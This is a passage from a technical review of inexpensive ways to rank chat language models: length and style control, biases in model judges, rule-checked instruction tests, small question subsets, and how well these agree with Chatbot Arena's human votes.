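where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two θ values represent the models' general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the two ψ values represent how much difficulty affects each model.

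After fitting these numbers to the verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, which gives the longer answers a 68% win rate instead of the 50% they would get with the term set to zero.

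With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. GPT-4-0613, whose answers were short, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The Spearman correlation with Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The increase also depends on the reference ranking. Lin and colleagues found that length control lowered AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's ranking of 14 models on hard English prompts from 0.960 to 0.924. Length control also can't make up for prompts that are too easy or too similar. Lin and colleagues give the example of a modified Llama 3 8B that beat the much larger Llama 3 70B on length-controlled AlpacaEval (44.7% to 34.4%) but lost to it on WildBench (53.9 to 60.4). The small model did about as well as the large one on creative and information-seeking tasks, and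 AlpacaEval consists mostly of information-seeking prompts.

The length correction can also be too large, because people dislike some short answers too. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), people preferred deliberately concise GPT-4 answers to the baseline's answers 10.8% of the time. The judge's figure was 16.0% before the length correction and 35.2% after it. When the baseline answers were of similar length, people chose the concise answer 29.6% of the time and the judge 28.4%. Generating suitable baseline answers takes more work than running a regression, but people and the judge then make the same comparison.

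A developer could also exploit the regression by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

### Formatting and style control

Judges may also favour headings, bold text and bulleted lists. Li and colleagues extended the regression idea to these features, following the method that Arena uses for human votes. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

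P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four Z values are the differences between the answers in length and in how densely they use headings, bold text and lists, and the γ values measure how much each difference influences the verdict. The program calculates each difference as (A − B)/(A + B) and then rescales it. A 520-token answer differs from a 500-token one by only 0.02 on this measure, while a 40-token answer differs from a 20-token one by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both as a difference of 20 tokens.

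In the same study, an instruction to explain everything in as much detail as possible raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on Arena-Hard from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the same instruction lowered it from 41.7% to 39.8%. Li and colleagues tried four style instructions on three models, asking for detail, a chatty tone, heavy formatting or no formatting. With style control, all four lowered the score.

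Style can still affect scores under style control. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 13 points when told not to use formatting, even after the adjustment. The instruction may have made its answers worse, or the four features may miss some of what raises the judge's ratings. Length was the most influential of the four features, but the method can't show whether a long answer won because it was long or because it contained more useful information.

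### Position

A judge may favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the first answer both times, each model gets one win and the bias cancels out. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which requires only one judgment per pair but balances the bias only on average.

Position bias may do little harm to a ranking. When Li and colleagues judged each prompt only once, with the baseline's answer always first, the correlation with Arena was 0.947, compared with 0.932 when they used both orders. A fixed order probably helps or hurts every tested model by a similar amount, so it changes the win rates more than the ranking. Judging in both orders raised separability from 80.5% to 87.4% but doubled the number of verdicts.

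### Favouring the judge's own family

Judges also tend to prefer their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than humans did, and four Claude models 0.8 places lower. When they combined its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the OpenAI models averaged 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and the Claude models 0.4 places higher. These shifts are small, but 0.6 places is enough to matter when two companies' best models are next to each other in the ranking.

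The bias does not always determine the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Claude and Mistral both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

The choice of judge can matter more than this small test suggests. On Arena-Hard, the correlation with Arena's English ranking was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Claude 3 Opus was one of the best chatbots of its time, so a model that gives good answers is not necessarily a good judge of them. On WildBench, however, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar results as judges, possibly because the checklists give every judge the same criteria.

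Together, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.965 on Arena-Hard, better than either judge alone. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) as judges on Arena-Hard's prompts and averaged their scores. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with Arena's, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had placed another version of GPT-4 second instead of fourth. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4.

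This result comes from ranking very few models. The published correlations are consistent with a ranking of nine models in which GPT-4 put six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order and the panel put four. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku each did better than GPT-4 as single judges, so some of the panel's advantage may come from GPT-4 doing unusually badly here. The evidence for combining judges from different companies is stronger than the evidence for using small judges, because the Arena-Hard results also support combining companies.

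### Models that judge each other

Two systems have the ranked models compete and judge one another instead of using a single judge. *Auto-Arena* uses questions written by a model rather than real user prompts. Two models answer a question, criticize each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions over three rounds. The five highest-ranked models, excluding the two contestants and any related models, then read the debate, discuss it and vote.

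The method's ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with Arena's English ranking. The correlation was 0.867 without the debates and 0.883 without the judges' discussion. With nine models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.017, so three or fewer swaps could account for the debates' whole contribution. The discussion raised the probability of two judges agreeing from 53% to 64%, but judges who read each other's opinions may converge without becoming more accurate. Debates also reward models for finding faults in an opponent, a skill few people need from a chatbot.

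In *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), every model judges all the others. Comparing all pairs on MT-Bench's questions would take 2.2 million verdicts, so the system adds models to the ranking one at a time. It first compares a new model with the one in the middle of the list, and the other models vote on the two sets of answers. If the new model wins, it is next compared with the model in the middle of the upper half, and so on. A list of 63 models takes six such comparisons. The system then compares the new model with its closest neighbours until its position stops changing. On MT-Bench's questions, this method took about 520,000 verdicts.

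Giving more weight to the votes of higher-ranked models raised the correlation with Arena slightly, from 0.949 to 0.957 on the same questions. With Llama 3 70B as the only judge, the correlation was 0.815, partly because that model favoured itself and other Llama models. But Qwen2 70B alone reached 0.938, so a well-chosen single judge came close to the whole group.

The full system's ranking of 66 models had a correlation of 0.974 with Arena's overall ranking. In the same comparison, MixEval reached 0.965 without a judge of this kind. Yin and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the models' ranking was most like the average ranking. This makes the results more stable, but it removes questions that reveal a model's unusual strength or weakness.

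### Newer versions and judges

Arena-Hard's original baseline is now easy to beat. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues in August 2026, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, won 81% of its comparisons with GPT-4-0314. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and stronger baselines, and Qwen3.5-9B won only 50% on it. The new version adds creative writing, which partly offsets the original's concentration on code. Its baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The software uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, while the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. The method includes style control. A separate version, m-Arena-Hard, contains the prompts machine-translated into 23 languages.

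Results from different judges are not directly comparable, so when a company withdraws a judge model, nobody can add new models to the old results under the same conditions. This will happen to the original m-Arena-Hard results, because OpenAI has been retiring their judge, GPT-4o. Lushtaku and colleagues therefore recommend open models as judges, since anyone can keep a copy. Researchers still often use closed ones. *DSArena* (2026), a November study of models that write data-analysis reports, compared human votes with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro.

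The judge in *JudgeArena* gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A)))

A score of 10 against 9 gives the higher-scoring model a 57% chance of winning, and 10 against 1 gives it 94%. Using these probabilities instead of counting every lead as a full win made the ratings more accurate. With 2,000 verdicts from the open model Gemma 4 31B, the ratings of 20 models differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to rank models of similar strength.

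Single verdicts agree only weakly with human votes. Lushtaku and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The general-purpose models they tested as judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 prompts themselves, they reached only 0.2, so most of the disagreement comes from people disagreeing with each other.

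### What the judging costs

The estimates from 2024, by Li and colleagues for the first three tests and Lin and colleagues for WildBench, are for testing one model:

| Test | Prompts | What the judge does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Marks each answer | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Compares with one baseline | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares with one baseline in both orders | $20 |
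| WildBench, WB-Score | 1,024 | Marks each answer with a checklist | $5 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | 1,024 | Compares with three baselines | $15–20 |

Ni and colleagues estimated much higher costs for AlpacaEval and WildBench. WildBench costs 8 to 33 times as much as MixEval-Hard by Lin and colleagues' figures, not 150 times.

Judging has since become far cheaper. The general-purpose judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested with their own settings cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts, which is enough to evaluate one model on Arena-Hard. The cheapest, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with human votes as well as any other. Writing the answers can now cost more than judging them. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 600 tokens per answer, its 500 answers cost $3, twelve times as much as the cheapest judge.

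## Cheaper scores from rule checks, judging ability and small question sets

Model judges now cost little, but their preferences still affect the scores. Some tests don't need a judge to grade new answers. A program can check whether an answer obeys simple rules, or the model being tested can act as a judge and be scored on its verdicts. Researchers can also run a small part of an existing long benchmark and estimate the results for the rest.

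### Checking instructions by program

IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. There are 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing at least 400 words, mentioning a keyword three times, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. Each of the 541 prompts attaches one to three instructions to an ordinary task. For example, a prompt might ask for a letter to a landlord about a damp wall, in exactly three paragraphs and with at least two placeholders in square brackets. The program would count the paragraphs and placeholders but would not check whether the letter mentions the damp wall.

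To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues added randomly chosen instructions to basic tasks, had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked every prompt by hand. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that several prompts still have constraints that no answer can satisfy together, so even a perfect model would score slightly below 100%.

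A strict check can fail a good answer for a trivial reason. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the extra asterisks break the match. IFEval also has a loose score, which tries eight versions of each answer, with and without the first line, the last line and the formatting marks, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This can wrongly accept an answer, since cutting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions on the strict check but passed only 76.9% of the prompts, because a prompt counts only if the model follows all its instructions.

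Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* that IFEval's loose score had a Spearman correlation of 0.919 with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models, although Zhou and colleagues did not design IFEval to predict votes. General capability probably explains much of this, because a model has to keep track of several requirements while writing a long answer. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot may also matter, since it teaches models to follow instructions, and voters notice when a model ignores an explicit request. Unlike MixEval, IFEval makes the model write essays, emails and poems, even though its program checks only their form.

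Developers can raise a model's IFEval score by rewarding it during training whenever the checking program accepts its answer. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on checkable constraints and improved their counting, formatting and use of keywords. Those skills don't make explanations clearer or advice wiser. *LIFT* (2026), also about training models to follow instructions, describes the gap between obeying constraints and succeeding at the task as important.

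Some rule checks have also become too easy for models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) excluded rules such as writing only in capitals from a related test because models often scored 90–100% on them. A score of 90% on 541 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, which is too wide to separate many leading models.

Rules can also check some of an answer's content. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, wrote 50 short-answer questions in Japanese based on the national school curriculum. They selected 1,000 reference answers per question from millions that three language models had generated. A program scores a new answer on how closely its short runs of characters match the reference answers, how few of those runs are rare, and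 how many required terms it includes. An answer about superconductivity, for example, needs terms such as "temperature", "resistance", "zero" and "magnetic".

The scores correlated strongly with GPT-4o's grades, but Imajo and colleagues did not compare them with human votes. The scores can therefore differ from human preferences both because the program's scores differ from GPT-4o's grades and because GPT-4o's preferences differ from people's. The method also suits only questions whose good answers use similar words, and an answer that merely listed the required terms would get full marks on the last of the three measures.

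### Scoring a model on how well it judges

In AlignEval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, the model being tested reads a prompt and two stored answers and picks the better one. Its score is the agreement between its picks and those of a reference judge, measured with Cohen's kappa. AlignEval doesn't evaluate any answers written by the model itself.

This can work only if models that judge well also answer well. To test that, Liu and colleagues had 15 models answer the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders, and the researchers ranked the models by win rate. They then had the same models judge these pairs of answers and ranked the models by their agreement with GPT-4o. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971.

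That figure excludes the comparisons in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, which were 50.7% of the total. With them included, the correlation was 0.793. An inconsistent verdict usually means that the two answers were about equally good or that GPT-4o was guessing, so agreeing with it is weak evidence that a model judges well. With the same filtering, the correlation was 0.94 on WildBench's prompts but 0.839 on AlpacaEval's, which are easier and more open-ended. Weaker reference judges generally gave lower correlations.

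GPT-4o produced both rankings, so the 0.971 does not measure agreement with people. A model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would do well as both a writer and a judge, even if voters disliked its answers.

The finished benchmark has 2,671 pairs of answers, with one set of labels from GPT-4o and another from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing a new model requires no paid judge. The model does have to read every pair, which would come to about four million tokens at 1,500 tokens per pair, but its replies are only a few words long.

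AlignEval alone had a correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 0.856 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 using Claude's. Averaging each model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised this to 0.946 with either set of labels (the paper's introduction gives 0.94). IFEval alone had a correlation of 0.919, so AlignEval added only 0.027. With 23 models, correcting the rank of a single model that was seven places off would raise the correlation by about the same amount.

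The labels also favour models related to the reference judge. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranks second among the 23 models with GPT-4o's labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first with Claude's. Because the labels are fixed, a newer model that judges better than GPT-4o is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with GPT-4o's label. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score without improving its answers by training it specifically to judge. Adding IFEval makes this less effective, because the model must then also write something, but a developer could train for both.

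### Consistent verdicts without an answer key

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, dropped the reference judge as well. They had each tested model judge many pairs of stored answers and measured how steadily it preferred one of the two models that wrote them. If p is the share of comparisons between two models that the first one wins, counting a tie as half a win, then

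Consistency = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

where the average covers all the pairs of models. For a single pair, a judge that prefers the same model 90% of the time has p(1 − p) = 0.09 and scores 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. At 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and the score is only 0.04. A judge that picks each model half the time scores 0. The idea is that a capable judge keeps noticing that one model's answers are better, while a weak judge's verdicts are closer to random.

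The stored answers came from 2,800 comparisons among 35 mostly older models, on prompts that Arena's visitors had written. Each judge wrote a paragraph explaining its preference, then extracted a verdict from it, because weaker models otherwise tended to answer the prompt instead of judging. Each pair of models appeared equally often in both orders, to offset position bias.

For 24 judges, the Pearson correlation between consistency and Arena score was 0.91. Estimating a judge's Arena score from its consistency gave an average error of 35 points, compared with 78 points for guessing the group's average every time.

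Among the ten strongest judges, the correlation was just 0.12, partly because of range restriction. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.70. The score may also have a ceiling. A weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, and a perfect judge would prefer that answer, which lowers the judge's consistency. Once judges recognize most of the real differences, further improvement may not raise the score. Llama 3.1 405B, sixth of the 24 on Arena, had the highest score, 0.257, which is equivalent to preferring the same model about 75% of the time in every pair.

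Stored answers from pairs of models with very different Arena scores were the most useful, and the ten most unequal pairs alone gave a correlation of 0.88. Picking those pairs requires human rankings of the older models, although Ramaswamy and colleagues present the method as needing no human data. The formula itself needs none.

The formula doesn't measure whether verdicts are right. A judge that preferred the worse model 90% of the time would also score 0.64. A developer could therefore raise the score by training a judge to apply any consistent preference, such as always choosing the longer answer, as long as some models usually write longer answers than others.

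### Estimating a benchmark from a few questions

Since models tend to get similar questions all right or all wrong, many of the questions in a long benchmark add little. To find the most useful ones, researchers borrow item response theory from the design of school and university tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from a large table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used in *tinyBenchmarks*,

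P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and β makes the question harder as it increases. The curve is the same one that Arena uses for two competing models, except that a model now competes against a question. Two invented questions show the effect of α:

| Model's ability θ | Chance of a correct answer if α = 2, β = 1 | Chance if α = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
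|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 62% |

Both questions suit a model of ability 0.5, but a right answer to the first is much better evidence that the model is strong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a flat curve like the second means even some very able models got the question wrong. In *tinyBenchmarks*, θ and α can each be a list of numbers, to allow for a model that is strong in one skill and weak in another.

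Maia Polo and colleagues fitted these values to the published results of several hundred models. For each benchmark, they sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values and kept the question nearest the centre of each group. A new model answers only those 100 questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. For example, if there were three groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, a model that got the first two groups' questions right and the third's wrong would have an estimated score of 80%.

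The method then makes a second estimate by working out the model's ability from the same answers and using the formula to predict its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the average error for recently released models was 1.9 percentage points. For a model that gets 60% right, a score from 100 random questions would typically be off by about 4 points. The same approach reduced AlpacaEval 2.0 from 805 prompts to 100, which cuts the cost of its judge by seven-eighths.

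Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, compressed six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, into a short test. They used results from more than 5,000 models on 28,632 questions. To make the test work for both weak and strong models, they divided the range of abilities into bands and picked the question that gives the most information about models in each band. The published version, *Metabench* (2025), reproduced individual benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points and the total score with an error of 0.58.

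These errors are measured against the full benchmark, not against human judgement. Even a short MMLU that ranked models exactly as the full one does would correlate with Arena only as well as MMLU itself, which was 0.83 in Ni and colleagues' comparison. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a model's results on more questions from tasks it has already attempted and predicting its results on different tasks. Using a model's answers on a short MMLU to estimate its results on the rest is the first kind of prediction, while using them to estimate how people will like its letters and advice is the second.

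Small sets are also easy to game. Each of the 100 MMLU questions represents about 140 others, so memorizing one answer can add roughly a percentage point to the weighted score, compared with less than a hundredth of a point on the full benchmark.

### When small sets mislead

A small question set can estimate scores well on average and still put similar models in the wrong order. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap between two models at which a short test ranks them in the same order as the full test at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no selection method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For models two points apart, the best method ordered them correctly no more than 65% of the time.

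Comparing models with closer scores often required about 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. With 500 random questions, models two points apart were ranked correctly more than 90% of the time. Models of the same size are harder to rank because they tend to have similar scores. When Yauney and colleagues compared models with 8 billion parameters using 25 questions, 51% of the pairs were too close to rank reliably.

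New models pose a separate problem because every selection method relies on results from older models. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones, and after rapid jumps in capability. They recommended regularly updating the selected questions with results from newer models.

Selecting the questions also requires results from enough older models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions that predict the total score without duplicating each other, then used regression to estimate the total. With results from 30 or 50 models, their method had smaller errors and ranked models more accurately than earlier methods, but it performed poorly with results from only a few.

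A few of a new model's own scores help a great deal in predicting its benchmark results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted the benchmark scores of 27 new models using only a few of each model's scores and data from before its release. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement seems to be automatic, because the calculation counts the known scores as having zero error. The study also found that these few scores helped more than adding more old models to the data.

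### Estimating Arena from several benchmarks

*Project MPG*, by Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), also uses a small number of existing questions, but it aims to estimate a model's place on Arena rather than its score on a particular benchmark. The questions cover factual recall, sensitivity to social bias, and university-level mathematics and computer science. Each area has about equal weight, so a model that scored 80%, 95% and 50% would get roughly 75% overall. The method also reports how many requests a model can answer per second.

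Project MPG's score had a Pearson correlation of 0.916 with Arena, compared with 0.772 for MMLU, which has about ten times as many questions. MMLU had the higher rank correlation, at 0.846 compared with 0.687 for Project MPG. Rank correlation is more relevant to choosing between models, because a few widely separated models can produce a high Pearson correlation even when many of the others are in the wrong order.

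The sample is too small to settle which test is better. Spangher and colleagues evaluated 14 models, but the published p-value for the 0.687 correlation implies that it covers only 13, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The p-value for the 0.916 correlation fits only nine or ten models, so either that comparison left some out or one of the two numbers is wrong.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the test, are unlike the way people use chatbots. All the questions come from public benchmarks, so a developer could raise the score by training on them. Still, *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (2025), a later paper on the same approach by researchers mostly at Google, reports that their organization has widely adopted the method, for example to check whether further training has made a model worse. Successive versions of one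 model usually differ only slightly, so this use requires close comparisons, which short tests handle worst.

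## Whether the agreement survives newer models and training to the test

Most of the published correlations between cheap tests and Arena come from 2024 measurements of models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may differ in ways that a test misses. Developers may also have tuned them to do well on the test, which can raise a score without improving the answers people get.

### A re-test in 2025

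In the paper that introduced AlignEval, Liu and colleagues also checked how well several older tests still agreed with Arena. They used 23 models and Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025, and repeated the comparison with the ordinary ranking. These are the Spearman correlations, next to the ones that each test's developers had reported:

| Test | At release | 2025, ordinary ranking | 2025, style-controlled ranking |
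|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 | 0.727 | 0.816 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard, unadjusted | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| IFEval, loose score | none reported | 0.893 | 0.919 |

With 23 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.816 runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. The interval for the original 0.96, from 34 models, is about 0.92 to 0.98, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Averaging each model's ranks on MixEval-Hard and IFEval gave a correlation of 0.900, slightly lower than IFEval alone.

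Liu and colleagues conclude that all the tests agreed less with Arena than they did at release. For Arena-Hard, this depends on which Arena ranking is used. Its agreement with the ordinary leaderboard was 0.936, about the same as the 0.932 that Li and colleagues found for the English leaderboard in 2024. The agreement between its style-controlled scores and the style-controlled ranking was 0.882, compared with 0.986 at release, though the release figure was for hard prompts only.

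### The highest-ranked models in the re-test

These five of the 23 models ranked highest on Arena:

| Model | Arena rank | MixEval-Hard | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 63.3 | 83.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 51.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 65.5 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 89.3 |

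Listed in Arena order, the five models rank third, fifth, fourth, second and first on MixEval-Hard. The differences in rank are 2, 3, 1, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 34 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. MixEval-Hard therefore ranks these models in almost the reverse of the human order. For the same five models, the correlation with the Arena order is 1 for Arena-Hard and 0.7 for IFEval.

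Five models are too few to show that MixEval-Hard gives a misleading ranking of the top models. A random order would give a correlation of −0.7 or lower about 12% of the time. Four of the five MixEval-Hard scores lie within four points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about three points, so the test separates only Flash-Lite from the rest. The top five of 2024, which gave a correlation of 0.6, were mostly different models, and their ranking did not use style control.

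With the next five models added, the correlation over the top ten is 0.49 for MixEval-Hard, 0.41 for IFEval and 0.34 for Arena-Hard. None of these tests was a good guide to choosing among the ten models. Arena-Hard ordered the first five perfectly but did worst of the three on all ten, so anyone who picked a test by its result on the first five would have been misled.

### Comparisons that show no decline

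Yin and colleagues report correlations between MixEval and Arena of 0.954, 0.963 and 0.965 in comparisons of 15, 30 and 66 models, which seem to contradict the re-test. However, they took the MixEval scores from its public leaderboard instead of running it themselves, and used whichever models also appeared on Arena. Most of that leaderboard dates from June 2024, so going from 30 to 66 models probably added few newer models. The result confirms that MixEval agreed with Arena on the models of its own time, even with a later Arena ranking, but provides little evidence about newer ones. In the same comparison, the correlation for MMLU-Pro fell from 0.952 with 15 models to 0.897 with 66.

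Broad indexes of benchmark scores also track human votes, but less closely than the best correlations from 2024. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, built a capability scale from many benchmarks. Its Spearman correlation was 0.70 with Arena's ranking across 69 models and 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index across 504. The closer match between the two benchmark indexes may be partly because they share some tests.

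Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed the votes themselves, from 128,317 English-language comparisons that Arena released from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. They measured capability with version 2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of seven benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and code.

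They report a correlation of 0.66 between this index and the accuracy of 106 models' answers, as scored by a model judge, GLM 5.2, rather than by human voters. Fradkin and colleagues also estimated each model's appeal to voters and compared it with the model's index score. A ten-point increase on the index was associated with an increase of 0.25 in the exponent of the Bradley-Terry formula, equivalent to about 43 Arena points or a 56% win rate. Ten points is a sizeable difference, since the standard deviation among the models was 14.

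Accounting for the accuracy and style of each answer reduced the advantage to 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. So more than half of the index's link with votes seems to be explained by things voters can see in the answers, such as correct facts, length and layout. A benchmark that measures capability will track votes less well when developers change the layout of a model's answers but not its capability.

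### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a re-test of MixEval-Hard, AlpacaEval or IFEval against Arena's ranking of the leading models of 2026. Arena's AutoEval has figures for models released after April 2026, but Arena trained AutoEval on its own votes. The closest independent evidence covers either slightly older models or a special group of new ones.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Arena-Hard 2.0 on 22 models. About half were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The paper used each model in turn as the baseline for the others, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Kendall's correlation with Arena averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline. At 0.48, the benchmark puts 74% of pairs of models in the same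 order as people do. The original Arena-Hard reached 0.80 in 2024, which is 90% of pairs.

A very strong baseline is the least informative. With o3 as the baseline, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't show how the other models compare with each other. Even with the most useful baseline, o3-mini, two models got the same verdict on 39% of prompts on average. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a small difference, in which the better model wins 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, would take about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has.

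The baseline is not the main reason for the low agreement, though. When the judge compared every pair of models directly, the correlation with Arena was still only 0.495, and adding more prompts hardly changed it. With four other open models as judges, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.51. The judges therefore seem to prefer different responses than Arena's voters do. Style control may also contribute to the disagreement, since Arena has shown its style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025 and the judges' verdicts were not adjusted for style.

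The newest test is by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. They chose the data and wrote the training code themselves. Visitors to a site modelled on Arena then compared the ten chatbots blind, and the researchers ran them on 20 benchmarks. Some of the Spearman correlations with the human ratings were:

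| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.77 |
| Median result on 12 capability benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguished from chance. The two tests that use real prompts and a model judge did best, so the approach can still work on models trained in late 2026. But all ten models share a base model with 30 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of the time. They also varied widely in quality, with some giving very short answers, which makes the ranking easier to predict.

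In at least one field outside chat, an automatic score still matches people's ranking of the best models of 2026. *CineRecon* (2026) tests how well models reconstruct film clips. Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra second among 12 models on all three qualities tested, both by the automatic score and in people's judgment. This is encouraging for a narrow task where the original clip defines a good result, but a chat task such as writing a letter to a landlord has no such reference.

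A benchmark score may also not apply to the product people use. Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface (API), while most people use a chatbot app, where the company may add instructions or tools, or change the amount of reasoning. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ranked systems on nine benchmarks, once through the API and once through the chatbot. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 0.11 on MMLU and 0.07 on GSM8K. Scores on those two old tests may be too close together to give a stable order.

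### Why the agreement fell

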